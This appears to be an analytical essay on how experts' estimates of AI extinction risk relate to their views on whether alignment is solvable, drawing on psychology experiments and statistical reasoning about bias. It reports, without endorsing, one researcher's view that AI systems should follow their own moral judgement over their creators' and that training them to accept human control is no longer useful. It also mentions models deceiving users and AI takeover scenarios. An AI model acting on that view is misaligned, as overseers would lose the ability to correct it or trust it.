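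- an AI-driven economy takes the land that people need to grow food
- someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe, probably with a biological weapon
- a country starts a war because it wrongly thinks its military AI gives it a decisive advantage
- two powerful coalitions fight a war that destroys humanity

Dalrymple thought a pause of about 12 years, spent on improving alignment methods, might reduce the total from 5% to 2%, an avoidable share of 60%. This is surprisingly large, because only the first danger is directly about alignment failing. The estimate makes more sense if well-aligned AI would also help prevent the other dangers, and he does expect good AI systems to form a coalition that defends against bad ones.

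Dalrymple came to see AI as less dangerous and technical work as more promising, while losing faith in the policy he would ideally choose. In 2023 he strongly favoured international governance, but by January 2026 he had little hope for it, partly because China's progress in making chips meant that advanced AI would spread anyway. In July he said that the good news about alignment had made a slowdown less likely, because countries that are less afraid of their own AI have less reason to accept the risk that a rival will secretly break an agreement.

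### Is his change of mind good evidence about alignment?

Other researchers have questioned how he reached this view. Vendrov started a discussion on LessWrong by observing that Dalrymple seemed to have persuaded himself mostly through thousands of hours of conversation with language models. Vendrov thought that either the models had misled an expert who understood the risks unusually well, or the technical problem was basically solved. Some commenters preferred the less dramatic explanation that people who spend a long time with something can grow fond of it and judge it too kindly.

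Dalrymple concedes that existing benchmarks don't measure the quality he has in mind very well, that models still often try to deceive their users, and that his earlier self would have found the source of his new confidence suspicious. Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in *Dialogue*, thinks models give contradictory moral advice depending on how people ask, which is hard to reconcile with a stable grasp of goodness.

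Dalrymple also cites published research showing that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, as if good and bad behaviour lay along a single direction inside the model. He infers that training in one virtue should encourage others. That is plausible, but the research doesn't show that the tendency would survive in a much more capable system. His case is better evidence about how one person's beliefs change together than about whether alignment is nearly solved.

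### People who moved in other directions

Amodei became more cautious during 2026. In January, he wrote that the belief in inevitable doom is false and self-fulfilling, and expressed deep faith in humanity's ability to prevail (Amodei, 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*). By September, he had concluded that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

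The first of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Even if alignment methods are as good as they were in January, this is cause for more concern because they now have less time to improve. In his September essay, technical safety work still matters, but its benefit depends more on how fast everything else moves.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) attributes a fall in its author's P(doom) over about five years mainly to the properties of language models and to progress in aligning them. The author now thinks that alignment is harder than building the steam engine was but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and that researchers have done about 10–20% of the work. Even so, the essay concludes that researchers don't seem on track to finish before superintelligence arrives.

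Career moves are a poor guide to what someone believes about either question. Garriga-Alonso left safety work because he thought the present tools would be enough. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 for almost the opposite reason. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives".

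The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was switching to AI safety. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman was very worried about extinction and saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. He readily admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably achieve far more than better mathematical foundations for safety.

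Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, argues that the mathematics is still worth doing because reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. So someone can think their own work would barely change the risk and still consider it a good use of their time. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute without sharing the same level of concern, because he wasn't sure how worried he should be.

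### The limits of public statements

The 15 people in the table aren't a representative sample of experts. Several are famous because they hold unusually strong views, three work at Anthropic, and the selection deliberately covers a range of opinion. The number of people in each group therefore doesn't show how common that combination is, and a correlation calculated from the table would mostly reflect who was chosen. Leike's risk estimate is also about three years older than his essay calling alignment increasingly solvable, so he may never have held both views at once.

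Estimates can also change when other people repeat them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes a public post from September 2026 in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at "&gt;10% within the next decade". It then describes this as a risk by 2030, less than half that time. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) also gives 2030 and attributes the warning to Coxon, apparently combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's remark about the end of the decade.

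In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) adds that the danger applies "without proper safeguards". With that condition, Hubinger's estimate would be closer to the risk if nobody worked on safety than to the risk that remains despite such work, but the condition isn't in the two sentences that Shendruk quotes. Chen also reports that Hubinger said Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. That would be important evidence about how effective alignment work currently is, but the article's confusion over the 10% figure is a reason not to rely on the article alone.

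Experts also adjust their own estimates. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but that he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50%. He has explained that his lower public figures account for the opinions of people who are less worried. Both numbers can be sincere, but the higher one is what he would believe if he relied only on his own judgement.

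Some critics object to giving numbers at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a probability from a senior researcher sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. That is a good reason not to trust Hubinger's 10% as we would a weather forecast. It still shows that Hubinger doesn't consider the danger negligible. People could also use it to alarm the public, justify a policy or promote a company's technology, and professional incentives may influence which numbers people publish.

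Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that nobody says which outcomes are "similarly bad". Which outcomes count can greatly change an expert's estimate. Dalrymple regards the gradual loss of power by biological humans as "100% inevitable", and not necessarily bad. If P(doom) counted any permanent loss of human control, his figure would be close to 100% instead of below 5%. In 2023 Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover but a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

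"Alignment" is just as ambiguous. Garriga-Alonso uses it to mean that models do what their developers intend, and he considers it a good sign that they will probably accept correction. Dalrymple wants AI systems to use their own moral judgement, even when it conflicts with their creators' opinions, and thinks that training them to accept human control is no longer useful. The table groups the two men together because they both expect alignment to be fairly easy, but a model that one of them considered aligned could worry the other.

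## Psychological experiments on judging a danger and its remedy

When Dalrymple became more hopeful about alignment, his estimate of the danger fell. Sound reasoning could explain this, but so could a growing fondness for language models that made him more optimistic about everything related to them. We can't tell which from his statements, but experiments can provide better evidence on this kind of question. If psychologists give randomly chosen people information about one thing and their opinion of something else also changes, the first judgement has probably influenced the second.

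Psychologists have run experiments like this on subjects from nuclear power to burglary, mostly with students or members of the public.

### Liking a technology and fearing it

The riskier people think a technology is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found this pattern on two measures in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* and linked it to a person's overall opinion of the technology. For example, someone who likes nuclear power tends to think it is both useful and safe.

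This is odd, because the real relationship is probably the reverse. Societies put up with the dangers of driving because cars are useful, and they tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a general good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. They predicted that people in a hurry would rely on it more. To test this, they asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and pesticides. About half of the students had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit.

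For each student, Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit across 21 of the items. The correlation averaged −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the other. The difference was not quite statistically significant, even on a lenient test that looked only for a change in the expected direction.

They also calculated the correlation across students for each item, which is closer to what a survey about AI measures. The correlation averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 in the hurried group and +0.07 in the other.

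The students who weren't rushed may be the better guide to AI experts, who have had years to think about AI, and among those students the relationship was weak. But people who have thought about a subject for years may still answer a survey question about it quickly. One of Bensinger's respondents warned that a change of mood could move the answers by tens of percentage points, so the answers seem to be based more on feeling than on calculation.

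### Changing one opinion by giving information about another

In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave students at the University of Oregon short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. (The paper gives the sample size as both 213 and 219; the four groups add up to 219.) One group read that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that the benefits were low. Everyone rated both risk and benefit on a ten-point scale before and after reading.

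The passage about nuclear power's good safety record lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't describe any benefits.

Finucane and colleagues summarise the experiment with a correlation of −0.75, which makes the effect look more dependable than it was because it compares 12 group results. Individual students were much less consistent. A passage moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction only half of the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

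The effect has held up fairly well since. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same passages. The table shows how the rating that each passage did *not* discuss changed, on the ten-point scale:

| What the passage said | Rating it didn't discuss | Predicted change | Average change |
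|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The last result contradicts the prediction. People who read that a technology had few benefits judged its benefits to be lower, but they didn't judge it to be riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, or that news about benefits stirs weaker feelings than news about risks. They also mention other research that did not find the negative relationship.

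Neither experiment shows that feelings are the cause. People asked how risky something is might answer with its risk minus its benefit. Finucane and colleagues raise this possibility for the earlier findings, but their second experiment doesn't rule it out, because anyone who answered that way would also give a lower risk rating after reading about benefits. P(doom) estimates are ambiguous in the same way, since most people who give one have already subtracted the risk they expect safety work to remove.

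Judging AI's benefits is different from judging whether its dangers can be solved, so the affect heuristic's prediction for AI experts depends on whether their feelings about AI extend to safety research. If they do, the experts who fear AI most should also expect alignment methods to fail, and severity and tractability would be negatively correlated. Otherwise, the heuristic predicts no particular relationship. In Bensinger's 43 usable answers, the correlation between worry and avoidable share was about −0.06, which doesn't support a strong effect but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

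### Doubting a problem because of its solution

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University tested a different way for a remedy to affect belief in a danger. They argue that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, which Campbell said can be "more immediately threatening than the problem."

In a climate experiment described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, followed by a proposed solution. When the solution was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation in green technology. The proposed solution made no difference to Democrats' answers.

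A gap of 33 percentage points is very large for a change of a few sentences, but the experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If half of the largest sample were Republicans, the true gap could plausibly be from about 15 to 50 points, so it would be unwise to expect the same size of effect elsewhere.

The effect extends beyond Republicans. In another of the experiments, about violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such crimes happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

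Later work on other subjects suggests something similar. *Not My Pandemic*, an experiment with 438 Americans, found that conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when they read about government regulation. Liberals became less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when they read about market-oriented solutions, but this is a result about support for a policy and doesn't show that they doubted the danger.

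*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* reports a related experiment on climate change. Telling people that geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) might supplement emissions cuts made them less polarised about whether the science was valid. This fits solution aversion if sceptics became more willing to accept the science, but polarisation would also fall if believers became less sure. Some other experiments on climate opinion have found little sign of motivated reasoning, so the effect may depend a good deal on how researchers test for it.

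Distrust of the source could also explain Campbell and Kay's result. A Republican who sees a temperature forecast next to a call for a new tax may suspect that the people behind the forecast have a political aim, and trust it less for that reason. That inference might even be sensible, and it would produce the same figures for Republicans.

A halt to development is the remedy most likely to provoke this reaction in AI experts. Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks alignment research can't succeed in time. If she also accepted that the danger was great, she would have to seriously consider a halt, which might end her career. Solution aversion would make her more inclined to doubt the danger. A colleague who expects technical research to work can admit that the danger is serious without facing that choice. Among people like these two, finding the technical problem more tractable would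 therefore correlate positively with rating the danger as more severe.

But Campbell and Kay varied whether people liked the remedy, not whether it would work, and they didn't tell Republicans that a carbon tax would fail. So the prediction applies only to experts who dislike a halt and think it's the only alternative to successful research. Experts who would welcome a halt don't have this reason to play down the danger.

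Critics of AI safety sometimes suspect the reverse bias, that people exaggerate the danger because they want more regulation. The climate experiment gives little support to that suspicion, because Democrats were no more likely to believe the forecast when it came with a remedy they usually prefer. But they may already have been convinced, which would leave little room for an increase.

### Warnings that offer no way out

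Research on health warnings is more relevant to tractability because it studies whether people think a remedy would work. A smoker who hears that smoking kills and believes she can quit has good reason to try. If she is sure she can't, she may find it easier to decide that the danger is exaggerated.

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built this idea into the extended parallel process model. According to the model, people who hear a warning consider how serious the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. The second judgement depends on whether the recommended action works, which psychologists call *response efficacy*, and whether the person can carry it out, which they call *self-efficacy*. When both threat and efficacy seem high, people act to control the danger. When the threat seems high but efficacy seems low, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject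 or rejecting the message.

Tractability mostly means response efficacy, or how well the remedy works. An expert might think that alignment research works very well and still doubt that she personally has anything to contribute, so judgments of response efficacy and self-efficacy can differ for AI too.

Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) combined results from the experiments then available and broadly supported the model. Strong warnings changed behaviour most when they came with a convincing remedy, and produced the most defensive reactions when the remedy was weak.

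A larger analysis gave it less support. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested predictions from many theories, using 248 separate samples from 127 articles, according to PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, with the average person who saw such a message scoring higher than about 61% of the people in the comparison groups.

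Messages worked better when they included a statement that the remedy was effective or that people could carry it out, as Witte's model predicts. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired. If people regularly rejected warnings because they doubted the remedy or their ability to carry it out, some of those messages should have backfired.

This doesn't quite settle whether hopelessness leads to denial. *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) distinguishes warnings that leave out the remedy from those that cast doubt on it, treating the first as a baseline and the second as below it. Health campaigns have little reason to tell people that nothing can be done, whereas some AI experts say almost exactly that about technical research. The analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues also measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour,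 and people can fail to act on a danger they fully believe in.

If Witte's model applied to AI experts, those who came to think alignment was hopeless would tend to lower their estimate of the danger. Beliefs about severity and tractability would then be positively correlated, and few people would hold the "high and futile" view for long. Yudkowsky has held something close to this view for years, but the model describes only a tendency.

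Even if hopelessness didn't change anyone's beliefs about the danger, it could drive people out of safety research, and surveys of the profession would then miss them.

### When a climate message says the problem can't be solved

The experiment closest to the question about AI is a climate change study that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. It paired dire messages about warming with either a hopeful or a hopeless account of the solutions, then measured how sceptical people were that climate change was happening.

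Among people who strongly believed that the world is just, the dire message reduced scepticism when it included solutions and increased it when it didn't. People with a weak belief in a just world didn't show this pattern. One explanation is that an unpreventable disaster that strikes innocent people is hard to reconcile with a just world, so people who believe in one prefer to doubt the disaster.

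Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, set out to replicate this finding. They say psychologists still disagree about whether dire and solvable messages interact at all, and about whether the effect depends on personality. The 2011 result is therefore promising but uncertain.

If the effect carried over to AI, experts who expect the world to be fair would tend to think alignment is more solvable the more severe they think the risk is, while other experts might show no such correlation. A survey that combined the two groups would find a weaker correlation than the one in the first group.

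### What an experiment on AI experts could test

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives AI experts different accounts of how well alignment work is going and then asks how dangerous AI would be without it. Field's reading experiment involved AI researchers, but his articles varied the warning and not the remedy. In the experiment by Karger and colleagues, examples of unlikely events greatly reduced people's estimates of AI risk, but the participants were college graduates and the experiment didn't vary the remedy either.

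The AI Impacts survey may be the closest thing to a test on AI experts, though it wasn't designed as one, because it randomly assigned different wordings of a question about the danger. Researchers whose question mentioned losing control of AI gave higher estimates of the danger than those who got the general question, which is the opposite of what denial would produce. But the wording only described one route to catastrophe and gave no reason to think that control would fail.

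A better experiment would show some researchers a report of a safety method succeeding and others a report of one failing, then ask everyone to estimate the residual risk and the no-effort risk. Estimates of residual risk should be lower after reading about a success, because safety work looks likely to achieve more. Estimates of no-effort risk should change much less, provided companies would use the method only because of dedicated safety work.

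The theories make opposite predictions about how news of a working method would change estimates of the no-effort risk. Suppose Maya, who put that risk at 40%, reads that a method has worked. If she judges the risk by her general feeling about AI, the good news should make AI seem less threatening, and her estimate might fall to 35%. If she had been playing down the danger because she thought nobody could fix it, the news would make the danger easier to face, and her estimate might rise to 45%.

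Such an experiment would need about 190 people for each version of the report to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis. Field had about 22 participants for each article, but AI Impacts had more than 600 for each of its wordings, so enough researchers can be found.

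## What a correlation can and cannot show about motivated reasoning

Without such an experiment, people who suspect AI experts of bias usually point to who would benefit from the experts' beliefs. They can make that argument about almost anyone, because each of the four combinations of beliefs about severity and tractability serves someone's interests.

### Everyone has a motive

Safety researchers need the danger to be real and their methods to have some chance of working, or nobody would pay them. According to 爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), a Chinese technology article, the American blogger Kevin Bass accused the circle around Anthropic of helping to make AI risk an issue and then receiving the budgets and authority to solve it. Marc Andreessen made a similar charge in a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. He used the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers", in which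 Baptists supported Prohibition on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from it. Andreessen wrote that a cynic would suspect some of AI's apparent Baptists are bootleggers whose universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them to attack AI.

Money may not be the strongest motive. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week discussion between concerned and sceptical forecasters noted that if AI safety people are right, they are among the most important people in history. A superforecaster, by contrast, loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2 or 3%.

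The table gives the corresponding accusation for each combination, with an honest route to the same beliefs.

| Who | Severity | Does safety work help? | What they gain | Honest route to the same view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | High | Yes | Funding and status | They already thought so, and chose the job for that reason |
| AI developers | Low | Yes | Customers, and freedom to carry on | They have fixed many faults in their own systems |
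| Opponents of regulation | Low | No | Fewer rules | They see no way for software to take over, so they see no use in paying for protection |
| People who have given up | High | No | An excuse for not trying | They think the problem is too hard for the time available |

If all four accusations are true and the groups are the same size, half of the people who rate severity high think safety work helps, and so do half of those who rate it low. The correlation is then zero. A survey could therefore find no relation between the two beliefs even if every respondent had arrived at them through motivated reasoning.

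Critics also accuse the same people of opposite biases. Developers would seem to gain from calling AI safe, but *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists three popular theories about why they call it dangerous: to make the product sound powerful, to distract from nearer harms, or to get governments to shut out smaller competitors. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders with motives of their own are promoting the idea that AI safety is a paid campaign, though Johnston concedes that many of the groups issuing warnings are well funded too. If a motive would explain a high estimate and a low one equally well, the estimate is not evidence that the motive influenced it.

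Even when a belief matches a preference, it may be unclear which came first. Field asked respondents when they wanted AGI to be built. Those who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who wanted it never to be built gave 1.8. Perhaps people who want AGI soon persuade themselves that it can be turned off, but people who sincerely believe this also have less reason to want a delay.

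### Logic, worldview and deference

The simplest innocent explanation for a correlation is the arithmetic described earlier, which alone produced one of −0.65 between avoidable share and P(doom) in an invented population. Someone looking for bias should therefore compare a survey's correlation with the one expected without bias, which may be far from zero. In the invented population, for example, a correlation of −0.3 would be surprisingly weak.

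A second possibility is that both beliefs come from a more general view of what AI is. People with Field's "uncontrollable agent" view tend to compare future AI to a species, while those with the "controllable tool" view compare it to other software. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar. Its sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when humans reached their continents. Someone who starts from that observation will probably find AI both more dangerous and harder to control.

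If a shared view is the only link between two beliefs, the correlation between them should equal the product of their separate correlations with that view. Suppose that seeing AI as an agent has a correlation of 0.6 with severity and −0.5 with confidence in control. Severity and confidence in control would then have a correlation of

$$0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.30$$

A survey that measured both beliefs and each expert's view of AI could check whether the correlation disappears among experts who share the same view. If it did, the correlation could be explained without supposing that either belief distorts the other. The experts could still be biased, because they might hold their view of AI for convenience. For example, someone who sells AI systems has reasons to prefer thinking of them as tools.

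People also take their beliefs from each other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Deferring to peers can be sensible, since nobody has time to check every argument, but it makes surveys less informative than they look. Suppose 40 people work at four organisations, and everyone at each organisation adopts the opinions of its most respected member. A survey would collect 40 pairs of answers, but only four would be independent, and with four pairs even a correlation of 0.9 could easily be chance.

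Deference can spread bias too. If one of those four colleagues has engaged in wishful thinking about her own research programme, nine others will repeat her conclusion though they have no stake in it. Testing each of the nine for motives would not reveal the bias.

### How joining the field changes the correlation

Another problem with surveys of safety researchers is that beliefs affect who becomes one. Imagine 400 people, 100 for each combination of thinking the risk is high or low and thinking alignment is tractable or intractable, so that the two beliefs are unrelated. Those who think the risk is high and the work is useful are the most likely to join the field. But some join because the danger frightens them, even though they doubt the work will help, and others because the research looks promising, even though they doubt the danger.

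| Beliefs | People | Share who join | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, tractable | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| High risk, intractable | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Low risk, tractable | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Low risk, intractable | 100 | 5% | 5 |

For beliefs with only two possible values, the correlation comes from multiplying the numbers in the two matching groups, subtracting the product of the two mixed groups, and dividing by the square root of the four totals multiplied together. Of the 145 people who join, 100 rate the risk high and 45 low, and 100 think the problem tractable and 45 don't:

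$$r = \frac{60 \times 5 - 40 \times 40}{\sqrt{100 \times 45 \times 100 \times 45}} = \frac{-1300}{4500} \approx -0.29$$

A survey of the field would find that people who rate AI risk higher are less likely to think the problem is tractable, even though nobody has changed their mind. Of those in the field who rate the risk high, 60% think the problem is tractable, compared with 89% (40 out of 45) of those who rate it low. People who think the danger is small need another reason to join, and here they nearly always join because the work looks promising. Among the 255 people who stay out of the field, the correlation between the two beliefs is only about 0.01.

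The sign of the correlation depends on how people decide whether to join the field. If people who hold only one of the two beliefs join at a rate of 10% instead of 40%, the correlation among those who join is about +0.19. People leaving the field can also change the correlation. In the original example, if half of the 40 people who think the danger is great and the work is useless later leave for other jobs, the correlation weakens from −0.29 to −0.17.

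Selection can also hide real bias. Suppose that after joining, 29 of those 40 people come to believe the risk is tractable because they can't bear to think their work is useless. Of the people who think the risk is high, 89 now think it tractable and 11 don't. Of those who think it is low, the numbers are still 40 and 5. The correlation is almost exactly zero, although a fifth of the field changed their minds through motivated reasoning. The near-zero correlation in Bensinger's survey of safety researchers is therefore compatible with a good deal of motivated reasoning or with none.

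### Biased reasoning or different starting points?

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between wanting to reach an accurate conclusion and wanting to reach a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, but they accept it only if they can build a case that they think would persuade an impartial observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that their search was one-sided.

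On this account, sincerity and good arguments don't show that someone is unbiased. It also suggests that bias should do the most damage on questions where a clever person can build a respectable case for several answers. One such question is whether alignment methods will work on systems that don't exist yet.

But Kunda also described the objection that had put the idea in doubt during the 1970s, which was that people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Political scientists face the same problem. In 2019 James Druckman and Mary McGrath discussed it as one of "observational equivalence", meaning that biased and unbiased reasoning can produce identical data.

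Two researchers with no wishes at all can illustrate this. One thinks a new safety method has an 80% chance of working, and the other thinks 20%. Both read a study that reports success. They agree beforehand that the study has a 50% chance of being sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. If they follow the rules of probability exactly, they end up here:

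| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the method works, before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Chance the study is sound, after reading | 60% | 34% |
| Chance the method works, after reading | 90% | 37% |

The pessimist is right to trust the study much less, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a bad study. If the study had reported failure, the two figures for soundness would have been swapped. Each researcher would therefore rate the study more highly when it agreed with them, which looks exactly like motivated reasoning. But both researchers shift their beliefs in the direction of the evidence, and the pessimist shifts by more percentage points.

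Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that readers' prior beliefs confound two standard kinds of experiment. In one, researchers describe identical methods but change whether the conclusion is welcome. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. Both change more than the reader's motives, because readers usually also find an unwelcome conclusion implausible and have learned to distrust an unfriendly source. Campbell and Kay's climate experiment is open to the same doubt.

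The researchers in the example could still be biased. The rules of probability cover only how to revise a starting belief, and the optimist may have reached 80% through wishful thinking years earlier.

### When beliefs line up too neatly

Another way to look for bias is to ask whether a person's beliefs, taken together, are implausibly convenient. In Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, he argues that donating to the opera is best for that too.

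Two considerations can be correlated even if the best option on one is not the best on the other. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the fastest sprinter is hardly ever the best discus thrower, because top athletes specialise and because many other people are almost as fast and may throw better. If benefits to the arts and to welfare were unrelated, the best of 20 charities for the arts would have a 1 in 20 chance of also being the best for welfare. A moderate correlation raises that chance, but usually not by enough to make Oliver's claim likely, and it is much more likely that he is attached to the opera.

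For AI, the suspicious claim would be that the greatest danger facing humanity is also the one that extra work reduces most, and that the speaker was already doing the work it needs. Lewis's essay gives examples from charities working on animals and global poverty but none from work on the far future, where AI safety usually belongs. He admits that this probably reflects either his own bias or a selection effect, and that he has made such arguments himself in favor of work on global poverty.

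Lewis suggests watching for beliefs that don't change a person's plans when they should. If someone becomes convinced that AI is far more dangerous than she had thought, some of her plans would probably change. If she only finds new reasons to continue her existing research project, she should be suspicious of her reasoning.

Yudkowsky makes a related point about policy. As Stefan Schubert summarises it, arguments about a question of fact may reasonably all point one way, because we expect to find strong evidence on one side only. But there is no reason why "complex actions with many consequences" should have only good ones or only bad ones. A long list of evidence that misaligned AI systems would be dangerous therefore needn't arouse suspicion. We should be more suspicious of a belief that alignment research has no drawbacks, since success might, for instance, encourage companies to build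 dangerous systems sooner, or of a belief that halting AI development would have no downsides.

A good reply to both arguments is that some considerations really do point the same way. If few people work on a problem, the easiest useful work may not have been done yet, so neglect can make a problem more tractable. Some proposals are bad in almost every way, so people seldom debate them. Convergence is also unsurprising when someone chose an option because it did well on both counts. Unlike Oliver, who chose the opera first, a researcher who compared several careers and picked AI safety because the danger looked great and the work useful will naturally hold both beliefs.

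Weaker claims also need less defence. Someone who says that AI is a serious danger and that more research would help somewhat is not claiming that one option is best on every measure. As Lewis says, Oliver could be biased and still be right about the opera.

### Tests that could tell the difference

The sign of a correlation doesn't identify bias, so a useful test needs a result that honest and biased reasoners would produce at different rates. One option is to check the order of events. If people choose jobs that suit their beliefs, they should hold those beliefs before taking the job, whereas beliefs shaped by the job should shift after they start.

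Alexander points out that the AI company leaders who now warn about the danger gave the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed. He adds that experts without company ties are just as concerned. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Together, these points are fairly strong evidence against the theory that fear of AI is a trick to raise share prices. They don't show whether a leader's confidence in his own company's safety methods came before the company, which is the belief he now has most reason to protect.

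A proper test would ask the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that this is practical. In it, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose by only 0.20, but across the whole group, 15% of people raised their estimates by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. If the institute also asked about no-effort risk and tractability, and recorded changes of employer, it could compare people who changed jobs with people who stayed. But if a tenth of the 264 changed jobs, that group would have only 26 people, enough to detect only a fairly large shift.

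Even a clear shift in someone's beliefs after a job change would be ambiguous, because people learn things at work. One way Lewis suggests to distinguish insider knowledge from insider belief is to check whether insiders are better at predicting what happens next. If new employees at an AI company became more hopeful about alignment and also predicted the results of safety experiments more accurately, they probably learned something. If they became more hopeful but kept expecting better results than they got, bias would be a more likely explanation.

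The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides a partial test of this. It scored forecasts on the 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament whose answers were known, and found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. On four measures of AI progress, domain experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. The experts expected too little progress, whereas they should have expected too much if they had been exaggerating AI's abilities to make the danger seem greater. But the four measures are closely related, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and none of the 38 questions was about an alignment experiment.

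Another kind of test varies the order in which people receive information, which shouldn't affect what they finally believe. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, showed Americans reasons for or against real ballot propositions and examples of politicians who supported or opposed them. Some people learned about the politicians first and others last. If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, learning which party supports a proposition should have more effect when it comes first. It did not have more effect, although participants rated agreeable reasons as more persuasive, a pattern that earlier researchers had often taken as a sign of bias.

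In a second experiment, which had a very different result, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the beginning, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone read the same kind of information, so knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how people read it.

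This suggests looking for bias more among people who argue about AI in public, on either side, than among researchers who only answer a survey. The participants were judging ballot measures, so the size of the effect may not carry over. A version of the study for AI researchers could give everyone the results of a safety experiment without revealing at first whether a high score meant a safer model. Half would learn this before studying the details, and half afterwards. If the two groups then had different opinions of the safety method, their hopes or fears might have affected how they read the details.

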